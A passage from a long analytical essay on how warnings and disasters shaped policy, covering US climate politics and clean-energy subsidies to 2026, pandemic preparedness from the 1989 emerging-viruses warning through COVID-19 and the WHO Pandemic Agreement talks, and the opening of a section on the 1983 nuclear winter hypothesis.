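| Scientific information | Research papers, major reports and articles in popular science magazines | None from research papers; slight from the others. |
| Extreme weather | Droughts, floods, heat waves and hurricanes | None. |

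Public concern about climate change peaked when Republicans and Democrats were closest on the issue. In 2006 and 2007, Senator John McCain and a few other prominent Republicans worked with Democrats on climate bills. Jenkins concluded that educating the public would not by itself create demand for action, because people take their view of the threat from political leaders.

The study is weaker evidence of cause than this advice implies. Nine years provide only 36 quarterly observations, and several factors changed at the same time. In 2008, for example, the economy collapsed just as Republican opposition grew. When the researchers added the previous quarter's level of concern to the model, a common check, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They cited statistical research to argue that the check was unsuitable for such data. Politicians may also respond to events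 and the public, not just influence them. The safest conclusion is that concern moved much more closely with politicians' behaviour than with science or the weather.

### Does extreme weather change minds?

The finding on weather applies to the country as a whole. The researchers acknowledged that a flood may change opinions in one town without shifting a national average. An extension of the index to 2013, which used a different statistical method, did find some effect of weather.

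Gallup's figures also suggest that warm weather has a modest effect on worry about global warming. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, large majorities of Americans said the winter had been unusually warm, and each time worry was at least five points higher than a year before. But other things had changed as well, for instance Donald Trump had become president shortly before the 2017 poll. People also interpret the weather selectively. In 2026, 68 percent of those who had noticed a warmer winter attributed it to human-caused climate change, compared with 45 percent of those who had noticed a colder one.

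Some of the best evidence on how disasters affect voting comes from California. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared neighbourhoods before and after fires. Support for costly environmental ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect almost disappeared beyond 15 kilometres. In strongly Republican areas it was close to zero at any distance. Disasters apparently make people who already accept climate change more willing to pay to address it, but do little to persuade others.

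Extreme weather changes news coverage more readily, but its effect is limited. In January 2025, when fires destroyed parts of Los Angeles and Trump returned to office, North American coverage was 74 percent higher than the month before. In June 2026 Britain had its hottest June temperature on record and France its hottest day ever. European coverage rose by 26 percent from May, but MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) reports that it was still 34 percent below its June 2025 level. The heat and drought continued, and in August European coverage was 33 percent higher than a year earlier, while North American coverage was slightly lower. In 1988 a drought had helped make climate change a national issue in the United States. By 2026 the subject was familiar and partisan, and the heat and drought in Europe did not revive American coverage.

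### Why clean energy became cheap

In 1992 fossil fuels had no cheap replacement. Three decades later they did, at least for generating electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency, in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), gives these world averages for new projects, adjusted for inflation:

| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 90% |
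| Onshore wind power, per kilowatt-hour | 11.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 70% |
| Battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 | 93% |

The figures for solar and wind exclude the cost of backup for dark or windless hours, which is one reason the fall in battery prices matters.

Governments began paying for these technologies long before they were cheap. The United States introduced a tax credit for wind power in 1992, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels 20 years of payments for their electricity at far above the market rate. This created a large and predictable market, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to supply it. Costs fell as factories grew and engineers improved both the panels and the manufacturing process. Lower costs attracted more buyers, whose purchases paid for further growth.

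*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. Publicly funded research also contributed. Early subsidies therefore did much to make the technology cheap. Similarly, companies had left known substitutes for CFCs unused until they expected regulation.

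Cheap technology made later action easier, though mostly by making laws less necessary. Egan and Mullin found that 38 percent of America's clean power capacity was in four solidly Republican states: Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas. In 2021 Texas added more than two and a half times as much clean capacity as California, which came second. Its leaders did not want to fight climate change, but the state had wind, sun and open land.

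### A law that created beneficiaries

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, though more than one in six Democrats voted against it. The bill failed in the Senate in 2010. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but members from coal and manufacturing areas feared the cost to their constituents.

After failing to pass a cap on carbon emissions, Congress turned to subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. The law offered tax credits and grants to companies and households that built or bought clean energy equipment, at an initially estimated cost of about $370 billion over ten years. Egan and Mullin call it the most consequential climate law the United States had passed. Every Republican in Congress voted against it, so it needed the votes of all 50 Democratic senators, including Joe Manchin from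 the coal state of West Virginia.

Supporters also hoped the money would protect the law. In 2023, Egan and Mullin expected firms and workers in Republican states to vote, lobby and donate to defend their new industries. Their representatives would then have to weigh local jobs against the party's position.

In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits. But in July 2025 Congress repealed much of the programme in Trump's main tax and spending bill, and only two House Republicans voted no. The bill ended the tax credit for electric cars that September and those for home improvements and rooftop panels in December. Wind and solar developers had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or finish by the end of 2027, to receive the main credits. Electric car sales jumped before the credit ended and then dropped.

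The beneficiaries won some concessions. Wind and solar developers got more time to start building than the 60 days allowed in an earlier version of the bill. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage survived into the 2030s, and those for carbon capture and many factories remained. These industries had more Republican support than wind and solar did.

This outcome is evidence against the strong claim that spending protects itself by creating beneficiaries, but it is less clear how far it counts against the general idea. The credits were less than three years old, and many of the factories were unfinished. Republicans also put the repeal in the same bill as the tax cuts they most wanted, so members could not defend the credits without endangering those cuts. Still, firms and workers in Republican districts evidently mattered too little for many members to break with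 their party.

### Climate policy in late 2026

The second Trump administration has done much more than repeal subsidies. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and the administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention. In February the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The Energy Department is stopping utilities from closing several old coal plants, and in June the White House promised the coal industry about $700 million. Courts have overturned some of the administration's attempts to block wind and solar projects.

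Solar power has kept growing despite this. In May 2026 it produced more of America's electricity than coal for the first time in any month, 12.8 percent compared with 12.2 percent. Solar and storage made up 91 percent of the new capacity installed in the country in the first quarter. Some developers were probably hurrying to qualify for the expiring credits, so installations may slow.

Most other countries remain in the Paris Agreement, but their targets are too weak to meet its goals. UNEP estimated in November 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or between 2.3 and 2.5°C if governments kept all their promises. China, the largest emitter, promised in 2025 that by 2035 it would cut its emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak. The US government sent no delegation to the November 2025 summit in Brazil, where governments could not agree on a plan to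 move away from fossil fuels.

Americans remain divided by party over whether the federal government should do more about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew poll from March in which 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted more federal action. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

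## Pandemic preparedness from the first warnings to the aftermath of COVID-19

Pandemics differ from ozone loss and climate change in that smaller outbreaks repeatedly show people what a larger one could do. A new disease kills people within weeks, and the deaths are visible without a computer model. If dramatic events turn expert warnings into policy, the effect should be easiest to see with pandemics.

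The scares between 2003 and 2020 included SARS, bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19. The responses were not proportional to the harm. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but the most ambitious preparedness plan that Congress funded followed bird flu, which had killed about 60 people at the time, all in Asia.

### The warning about emerging infections

In 1989 the virologist Stephen Morse and John LaMontagne organised a conference on "emerging viruses" for the US National Institutes of Health. Many doctors then thought that rich countries had largely conquered infectious disease. Morse argued that new infections follow a pattern. Many come from microbes that already live in animals and reach people when circumstances bring them into contact, a process he called viral traffic. Nobody could say which virus would come next, but governments could build general defences that would help against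 most viruses.

The Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Infections* (1992) turned this idea into advice for the government. Its committee was confident that new diseases would appear, though it could not predict when or where. The United States had no comprehensive national system for detecting outbreaks of disease, except those spread by food or water. Official reporting covered a fixed list of diseases, so a new one could spread for some time before anyone noticed. The committee wanted the United States to lead efforts to build a global network that would spot clusters of unusual illness, identify the cause, share the data and help organise a response.

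Even this warning came after a disaster. Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist who co-edited the report, wrote in *Crowded at the Summit* the following year that it had taken AIDS to provoke a new look at infections people thought they had beaten.

The idea of emerging diseases spread widely. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote a strategy and started a journal on the subject, and an email list for reporting outbreaks had about 30,000 subscribers by 2003. Journalists, novelists and film-makers also took it up. According to an account on the history site Bunk, they always showed disease starting in the global South and moving north, which was historically false and stigmatised people in the South. In *Security, Disease, Commerce*, King compared the "emerging diseases worldview" with colonial ideas about medicine.

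The warning had less effect on budgets. In *Viral Traffic on the Move*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2003, Morse wrote that concern about emerging infections had helped to stimulate funding, but that bioterrorism had brought public health its first real infusion of new money in decades. This may be partly because campaigners against CFCs could ask officials to ban a product, while the 1992 committee wanted staff, laboratories and databases that governments would have to pay for every year, even in years without an outbreak.

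### Anthrax and SARS

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail, killing five people. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation the following January. State and local health departments received $940 million for preparedness that year. Congress almost unanimously passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which set up a federal preparedness programme.

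Sharfstein and Lurie trace the modern American system to that law in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (2023). Lurie led the federal preparedness office from 2009 to 2017, so the article is partly an assessment of her own work. They mainly criticise Congress for funding emergency programmes but not the ordinary public health services on which these relied. A health department might have a closet full of expensive new computers and radios while its other divisions lost funding year after year.

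SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770 before health officials contained it. Some doctors in southern China and Hong Kong apparently knew they were seeing something unusual but did not warn others. Morse thought that an earlier alert might have allowed officials to contain the disease near its source. He also warned that if SARS had spread as easily as influenza, it would have reached almost every country before the response began.

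The SARS outbreak led the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to adopt revised, binding International Health Regulations in May 2005. The old regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new ones required governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease, and allowed WHO to use unofficial reports. WHO's members had ordered a revision in 1995, but it had moved slowly. The episode fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window well, because a proposal already existed when SARS exposed the failure it was meant to correct.

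The regulations have no penalties, however. Countries had until 2012 to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, but only about a fifth said they had met the deadline.

SARS had little effect on American spending. In 2004 Congress set aside billions of dollars for new vaccines and treatments under the BioShield Act, but only for threats that the government associated with terrorism, such as anthrax, smallpox and radiation.

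### Bird flu and the president's book

From 2003, a strain of bird flu called H5N1 spread through poultry in Asia. It rarely infected people, but about half of the known patients died, and scientists feared it might mutate to spread easily between people. On November 1, 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic.

In the popular account, a book prompted President George W. Bush to prepare for a pandemic. Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* says he began reading John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, while on holiday at his Texas ranch. Back in Washington, he gave it to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her, "You've got to read this." She remembers him saying that the country needed a national strategy.

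The order of events in 2005 shows how much this can explain.

| Date in 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1 | Bush signs an order adding pandemic flu to the diseases for which the government can quarantine people. |
| July | He starts reading Barry's book. |
| August 29 | Hurricane Katrina strikes the Gulf Coast. |
| September 29 | The Senate votes for about $4 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. |
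| October 4 | Bush says that the military might have to enforce quarantines. |
| October 27 | The Senate votes for nearly $8 billion. |
| November 1 | Bush publishes a strategy and requests $7.1 billion. |

The quarantine order mentioned in CIDRAP News' *Bush suggests military-enforced quarantines for avian flu* (2005) shows that Bush's administration was already working on pandemic flu three months before he opened the book. The Senate held its first funding vote, covered in CIDRAP News' *Senate approves $4 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005), more than a month before the president's request. Senator Tom Harkin, a Democrat, sponsored the larger amount of $8 billion, which passed the Republican-controlled Senate by voice vote, according to California Healthline's *Senate Approves $8B To Fund Avian Flu Preparedness Efforts*. Five days later, Bush asked for slightly less.

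Some of the story also depends on old memories. Townsend told it in 2020, when the early months of COVID-19 made Bush's foresight look especially impressive. In the Good Morning America version, Bush read an advance copy of a new book, but the book had come out in 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* is better evidence because it dates from the time. It reported Bush saying that the book had heightened his concern, which implies that he was already concerned.

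The book may well have influenced what Bush did as president. Townsend was busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and at first did not welcome another project. Other advisers also had doubts. Without a president who cared about the subject, the administration might have settled for buying drugs. But the book's influence on him does not explain why flu was on the political agenda or why Congress was willing to pay. TIME's *Bush v. Bird Flu* suggests that Bush, under attack for his response to Katrina, also saw flu as a chance to look prepared and decisive.

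George W. Bush's predecessor, Bill Clinton, reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and then pushed for stronger defences, including planning for an influenza pandemic. Books seem to have moved both presidents to back work that specialists already wanted to do.

Bush's request also shows that politicians preferred to prepare with vaccines and drugs, which made up about 87 percent of the money. This included $2.8 billion to develop a faster way of making vaccines, in cell cultures instead of eggs. Only $251 million was for detecting and containing outbreaks overseas. CIDRAP News' *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (2005) adds that state plans would get $100 million, and quotes the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who worried that people were "putting all their eggs in the drug basket".

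Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005, in a bill that also protected makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from most lawsuits. Senator Edward Kennedy and other Democrats called this protection a gift to the drug industry, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic funding, liability shield clear Congress* (2005). Congress added $2.3 billion in June 2006, bringing the total to $6.1 billion, or 86 percent of the request, according to CIDRAP News' *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness* (2006). That year Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments that have no reliable market.

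The H5N1 pandemic never came, and attention faded. Tom Bossert, who worked in Bush's White House, said that it became harder each year to justify the money and staff. Parts of the plan remained unfinished, but BARDA survived, and in 2020 the government used its powers under the 2006 law to pay several companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines at the same time. As Downs predicted for the last stage of his cycle, the public had moved on but an agency created during the alarm was still at work. Its creation is a second example, after the spray-can ban, of a government acting on a forecast.

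### Ebola and the funds it left behind

An Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. The United States had only a few cases, but news that two nurses in Dallas had caught the disease from a patient caused a national panic just before the 2014 congressional elections. Governors of both parties ordered quarantines, and in some places police watched the homes of people who might have been exposed. That December, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding.

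International organisations created several new sources of money:

- WHO set up an emergency fund in 2015 so that it could respond to an outbreak before donors had sent anything.
- The World Bank started an insurance scheme for pandemics, financed partly by selling bonds to investors. Its strict conditions delayed payment for COVID-19 until April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. The Bank later closed the scheme.
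- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began work in January 2017 with about $460 million from governments and foundations. It pays for vaccines against diseases that companies would otherwise ignore.

CEPI was meant to keep vaccine development going between outbreaks, after delays and funding cuts had held back earlier vaccines. Researchers had experimental Ebola vaccines in 2014, but the epidemic was largely over by the time they had agreed on trials and completed them. Soon afterwards the American government withdrew funding for a Zika vaccine when that epidemic subsided. In early 2020 CEPI was among the first to fund COVID-19 vaccines. Lurie has worked for CEPI, so her favourable view of this approach is not independent evidence for it.

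The US National Security Council opened an office for global health and wrote a playbook for the next pandemic. In 2018 the Trump administration merged the office into another part of the Council.

### COVID-19 as a focusing event

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by preparedness experts, put the United States first in the world with 83.5 points out of 100. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on February 26, 2020. The country had strong research laboratories and experienced vaccine developers. But it also had old data systems and too few public health workers, and the CDC's first test for the COVID-19 virus failed.

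COVID-19 did more harm and received more attention than any other event in this history. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) asked whether it was a focusing event, testing it against each part of Birkland's definition. Birkland was one of the four researchers.

| Part of Birkland's definition | Their judgement on COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Sudden and relatively rare | Rare but not sudden. Weeks passed between the first reports from China and widespread infection in the United States. |
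| Harmful, or revealing possible future harm | Yes |
| Concentrated in one area or community | No. The harm was global, though uneven. |
| Known to policymakers and the public at the same time | No. Officials knew first. |

The last judgement is debatable. Chinese officials reported the outbreak on December 31, 2019, and the *New York Times* first covered it about a week later, on January 6, a day before CDC activated its emergency management system. DeLeo and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that most Americans heard little about the virus until February or March, and that Trump knew early how serious it was but played it down.

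They also measured attention by counting mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of speeches in Congress for each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They compared these counts with the number of cases in six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks. An extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with about 70 percent more entries in the congressional record and over 300 percent more newspaper stories. These percentages probably understate the effect, because the researchers read them directly from the coefficients of their model. The usual conversion would give about a doubling in Congress and a thirtyfold increase in the newspaper.

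Eight additional human cases of bird flu were associated with about 32 percent more entries in Congress. Members were evidently reacting to what the disease might become, since there were so few cases.

COVID-19 dominated the political agenda as a focusing event would, but none of the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020 aimed to prevent another pandemic. The laws, which included an $8.3 billion health package and $2 trillion in economic relief, paid for tests, medical care, wages, support for small businesses and other urgent needs.

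DeLeo and colleagues proposed that what governments learn from a crisis depends partly on how quickly cases build up and how long the crisis lasts. Bird flu built up slowly over several years, which gave officials time to prepare. SARS rose quickly and was soon over, so it drew attention but left little time for reform. COVID-19 rose quickly and lasted, which opened several policy windows, but legislators used them mostly for relief. This is a plausible explanation for the contrast between 2005 and 2020, although each type of crisis is based on only one or two diseases.

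Birkland's theory of focusing events mainly concerns agendas, and COVID-19 did change the agenda. COVID-19 is stronger evidence against the popular belief that a bad enough disaster will force governments to prevent the next one than it is against his theory. Excluding COVID-19 from the definition of a focusing event would be a poor defense of the theory, because a definition that leaves out the largest disaster in a century would not much help people who want to know whether disasters change policy.

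DeLeo and colleagues could not test that belief because they wrote during the pandemic. They thought Congress would probably reform public health once COVID-19 receded, perhaps as thoroughly as it had reformed security after September 11.

### The $65 billion plan

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics. More than a third was for vaccines, and the rest included treatments, tests, early warning and better protective equipment. Officials compared the plan to the Apollo space programme in ambition. They wanted Congress to provide at least $15 billion of the money immediately, in a large bill on social and climate spending.

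The House passed a version with much less money for pandemics, and the Senate never passed it. The Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced that bill in August 2022, included no money for the plan. Biden had also requested a larger sum, about $88 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide.

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and required Senate confirmation for future CDC directors, but provided little new funding. These changes were some of the reform that DeLeo and colleagues expected, though far less than what followed the September 11 attacks.

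According to Sharfstein and Lurie, legislatures in more than 20 states responded to COVID-19 by reducing the emergency powers of health departments. These binding measures made it harder for officials to use the methods they had used against COVID-19 in another pandemic.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

Governments made more progress internationally, at least in formal agreements. In June 2024, WHO members amended the International Health Regulations again and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

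On May 20, 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not yet bind any country, because countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, and at least 60 must then ratify it.

The annex is supposed to set the terms on which countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make with them. The main agreement says that participating manufacturers should offer WHO 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Many developing countries want firm guarantees, because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines for themselves. Governments of countries with large drug companies worry that strict terms would discourage research or delay access to samples.

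Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026 but missed the deadline. In June, WHO's leadership and Brazil asked world leaders for help in an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). When talks resumed in September, delegates were still discussing basic questions, such as which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that positions were getting closer and that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the original agreement's architects, however, warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

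In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That will be more than seven years after COVID-19 appeared, whereas countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol less than two and a half years after the first report of the ozone hole.

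The United States will not join the agreement under its present government. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and stopped its participation in the negotiations. He accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and of depending too much on China. The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026, and WHO lost its largest government donor.

### Panic, neglect and flat budgets

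Public health experts often say that governments alternate between panic and neglect. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), an editorial on the Asia-Pacific region, describes governments repeatedly increasing their efforts during an outbreak and withdrawing resources once the immediate threat has passed. To check this pattern in American budgets, the table compares regular funding with emergency money around each scare. The rows cover different programmes, so only figures within a row are comparable, and for bird flu even these match only roughly. All years are fiscal years except those of the outbreaks.

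| Outbreak | Regular funding at the start | Emergency money | Regular funding later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | $940 million in preparedness grants to states and cities (2002) | No large package | Congress close to cutting $130 million from state and local preparedness (2006 budget) |
| Bird flu, 2005 | $162.5 million in contracts for an H5N1 vaccine | $6.1 billion | $308 million for pandemic flu (2026) |
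| Ebola, 2014 | $390 million for global health security (2006) | $5.4 billion | $402 million for global health security (2017) |
| COVID-19, 2020 | $840 million for CDC preparedness (2021) | Trillions, mostly economic relief | $862 million for CDC preparedness (2022) |

The planned cut after SARS appears in a Senate speech given on the day of the first vote for flu money (Congressional Record, 2005). The global figures come from KFF's *The US Government and Global Health Security*, and the CDC figures come from Route Fifty's *‘Chronic Underfunding’ of Public Health Threatens Lives in US, Report Finds* (2022).

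The emergency column shows the "panic". "Neglect" is a less accurate word for what came next, because regular budgets mostly stayed flat in dollars, both during and after scares, and lost value to inflation. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) reports that CDC's preparedness grants to states and cities were $735 million in both 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than half their 2002 value. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that the hospital preparedness programme also shrank between 2003 and 2018.

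Emergency money is a poor substitute for a steady budget. Route Fifty reported that health departments mostly could not use the 2021 surge in funding to repair long-standing weaknesses because the money was one-time. A department cannot easily hire permanent staff with funds that will run out in two years.

The only clear and lasting rise in regular American funding followed the anthrax attacks, which killed five people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 times as many Americans but changed the regular budget very little. Funding did settle at the higher plateau Downs described, but most of that rise dates from 2002, and the number of deaths does not explain the timing. Fear of a human enemy probably explains it better. Bush used some of the same language about flu in 2005, when he spoke of a "danger to our homeland".

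International data also complicate the idea of a cycle. *Follow the money* traced more than $165 billion in aid for building health capacity and preparedness between 2016 and 2022, and found that most categories received fairly steady funding. Immunisation was the exception, rising from 15 to 40 percent of the total in 2022 because of COVID-19 vaccines. But the study period began just after one emergency and ended during another, so the study could hardly have detected any later neglect. It also defines preparedness broadly, and only about half of the money matched the standard international list of capacities.

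Funding later fell sharply. *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia* reports that donors spent $37.8 billion on the health response to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. In 2025 the closure of the United States Agency for International Development removed about $9 billion, and worldwide health aid fell by 21 percent, the largest single-year drop on record. The Trump administration closed the agency deliberately, for reasons that went well beyond health, so the drop was not the result of governments slowly losing interest.

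The Pandemic Fund, launched by leaders of the G20 group of large economies in November 2022, is one of the few lasting financial results of COVID-19. Hosted by the World Bank, it helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. According to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, the fund has awarded $1.4 billion in grants over three rounds, but in early 2025 it had raised only about half of its $2 billion short-term goal.

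*Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* describes the 2026 Ebola outbreak in East Africa as the region's first major Ebola outbreak in which governments could not count on outside help at its previous scale or speed.

In the United States, Congress has protected preparedness better than the president has. The budget of ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, rose slightly from $3.63 billion in 2025 to $3.69 billion in 2026 (ASPR, 2026). BARDA gets $1.05 billion of this, and a programme for "Disease X", a pathogen not yet identified, gets $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) gives CDC's core funding as $9.2 billion for 2026, and the administration has proposed $5.5 billion for 2027. Congress rejected similar cuts the year before, and the physician Jeremy Faust expected it to do so again (*The President's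 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, 2026).

Public health services can be disrupted even when the budget is stable. The administration cut thousands of public health jobs in 2025 and moved to cancel more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants. It released most of that year's hospital preparedness money nearly three months late, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025). In September 2026, Trust for America's Health blamed the system's weakness on both these disruptions and decades of low spending in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The group campaigns for larger public health budgets, but the job losses and delays are not in dispute.

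### Why so little changed

The $65 billion plan ran into trouble in the autumn of 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day and was constantly in the news. It lost out to other priorities in the same bill while attention was still high. Fatigue is the most obvious reason for the plan's failure, but it can better explain why nobody revived it. By 2022 many people were tired of hearing about the disease, and Downs would have expected their interest to fade.

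Party conflict explains some of the outcome. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years in which presidents and congressional leaders of both parties supported preparedness. COVID-19 ended much of that agreement, and the withdrawal from WHO is hard to imagine without that change. Yet grants to states and hospitals had been shrinking during the years of agreement, and Congress kept them steady in 2026, when the parties were bitterly divided. Partisanship was therefore not the main cause of the flat budgets.

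Loss of trust did more direct damage. Health officials were the obvious people to argue for preparedness, and many resigned under constant attack. Sharfstein and Lurie note that trust in American government fell to historic lows and that trust affected how many people died. Officials had also asked for closed schools, masks and vaccinations, so the public had felt the burden of a pandemic response in a way that Americans never felt the ban on CFC sprays. Preparation should make such measures less necessary, but the same officials were asking for both, and people who resented the restrictions had little reason to give them more money or power. This explains the state laws well, and it fits Downs's third stage, in which people turn away once they know what they would have to give up.

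The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made it harder to agree on how to prevent another pandemic. Many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect a laboratory accident there. The CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. China has not released the data that might settle the question. Controls on the wildlife trade would reduce the risk of animals infecting people, while stricter rules on risky research would reduce the risk of a laboratory accident. The dispute also gave critics a reason to distrust both WHO and virologists. But better tests, faster vaccines and more public health staff would help whatever the origin, so the dispute cannot explain why governments did not pay for them.

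Another explanation, which applies to every outbreak in this history, is that voters don't see the outbreaks that prevention stops, so they have no reason to thank anyone. Preparation can also look wasteful when a threat turns out to be mild. In 2009 a new strain of swine flu became a pandemic, and the government made vaccine using egg reserves it had built up after the bird flu scare. The strain was less dangerous than officials had feared, and the problems the response exposed led to no major reforms.

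The benefits of preparedness are invisible, which explains why regular budgets stagnated under both parties, before and after COVID-19. None of the other explanations can account for this alone. Invisible benefits may also explain why politicians preferred vaccines and stockpiles to staff, since a president can announce that the country owns 20 million doses, but nobody can count the outbreaks that a county health department stopped early.

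## Nuclear winter, the 1983 campaign and its effect

Advocates of pandemic preparedness could point to repeated outbreaks of disease, but nuclear winter has never happened, and only a nuclear war would fully test the idea. In the autumn of 1983, a group of American scientists brought it to the public with a professional publicity campaign. The news media, Congress and the Soviet government took up the subject, but nobody has identified a weapons plan or treaty term that changed because of it.

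### How a nuclear war could cool the climate

The hypothesis has six steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The flash of heat ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage.
2. The fires give off smoke. Burning oil and plastics produce a lot of soot, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Hot air carries the soot upwards. If many fires merge into a firestorm, which draws in wind from every side, the soot may reach the stratosphere. Sunlight then heats it and lifts it further.
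4. Winds spread the soot around the world. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower air, but it hardly ever rains in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years.
5. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly.
6. Crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war, and people far from any explosion starve.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the uncertainty grows. Scientists disagree most about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Past weapons tests released hundreds of megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), but they do not settle this because they were spread over many years and took place where there was little to burn.

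In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke a nuclear war would produce. They estimated that the smoke would cut sunlight at noon by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than 100, for weeks (Powell 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). They expected many survivors of the war to starve but did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

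Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made that calculation in *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* on December 23, 1983. Three of them had come to the subject by studying Mars. A spacecraft that reached the planet during a global dust storm in 1971 had measured warmer air and colder ground than usual.

Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive force directed at cities and industry. To estimate the smoke, they multiplied the area burned by the weight of material burned per square centimetre and by the share of that material that became smoke. For inner cities, they assumed 12,000 square kilometres, 10 grams and 1.1 percent, which gives about 13 million tons. For suburbs, they assumed 230,000 square kilometres, 1.5 grams and 3.6 percent, which gives about 124 million tons. The total from all sources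 was 225 million tons, and most of the remainder came from wildfires.

In this scenario, the average temperature inland in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −23°C within three weeks, nearly 40°C below normal, and stayed below freezing for about three months. For many large wars, Turco and colleagues predicted land temperatures of −15 to −25°C and daylight at a few percent of its usual strength. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* wrongly gives these temperatures as the size of the drop, which makes the prediction look much milder than it was.

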